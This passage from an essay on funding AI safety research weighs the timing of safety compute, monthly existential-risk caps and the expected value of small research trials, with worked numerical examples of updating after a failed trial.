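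However, later research may have better tools and far more computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines whether a company should use its safety computing early or late in a takeoff. In an example calibrated to figures from the AI Futures Project, halving capability research delays completion by 4.1 months. More computing power is available by the time the slower company reaches the later stages, which shortens the delay.

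Those months are useful only if safety researchers use them well. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk that each frontier company may cause, at perhaps 1% a month. A company that stayed at the cap for another 4.1 months would add about 4 percentage points to the total risk, so research during the delay would have to reduce risk by more than that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is, so both the best timing and the value of the delay are uncertain.

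### Paying to find out

A funder can commit part of the budget now and the rest after learning more. Suppose present work on C is equally likely to be worthless or to deserve a weight of 0.6, twice the original. The average is still 0.3, so a funder who had to allocate the whole budget today would keep the 56–44 split.

Suppose the funder first spends five researcher-years on C and learns whether the work is valuable or worthless. If it is valuable, the best use of the remaining 95 is to put about 81 more into C and 14 into B. If it is worthless, all 95 go to B. The expected value is 0.50, compared with 0.41 for committing the whole budget at the start, so a trial that uses a twentieth of the budget raises the expected value by about a fifth. The proportional gain is similar for the funder with ten researcher-years, even though the trial takes half its budget.

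This supports running small trials at several levels even when putting everything into one level is best under the formula. The five researcher-years that a threshold focus leaves in each of the other bands could be enough for these trials. A trial can also help other funders if the researchers publish their results, including failures.

Real trials are less conclusive. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models someone choosing between trying new approaches and putting more effort into existing ones. A failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard, and the best strategy in the model alternates between trying new ideas and returning to old ones. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested instead dropped their hypotheses for good after weak tests.

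The funder can allow for this too. If valuable work on C would show results in a trial only 40% of the time, and worthless work never would, a failed trial lowers the chance that C is worthwhile from 50% to 37.5%. The best response is to cut C's share from 44 researcher-years to about 28, including the five already spent.

Rapid AI progress limits how much anyone can learn this way, especially for B and C, where researchers have no system to test yet. If the first automated researchers arrive in 2027, the funder may get only one or two such answers before it has to commit the rest of the money.
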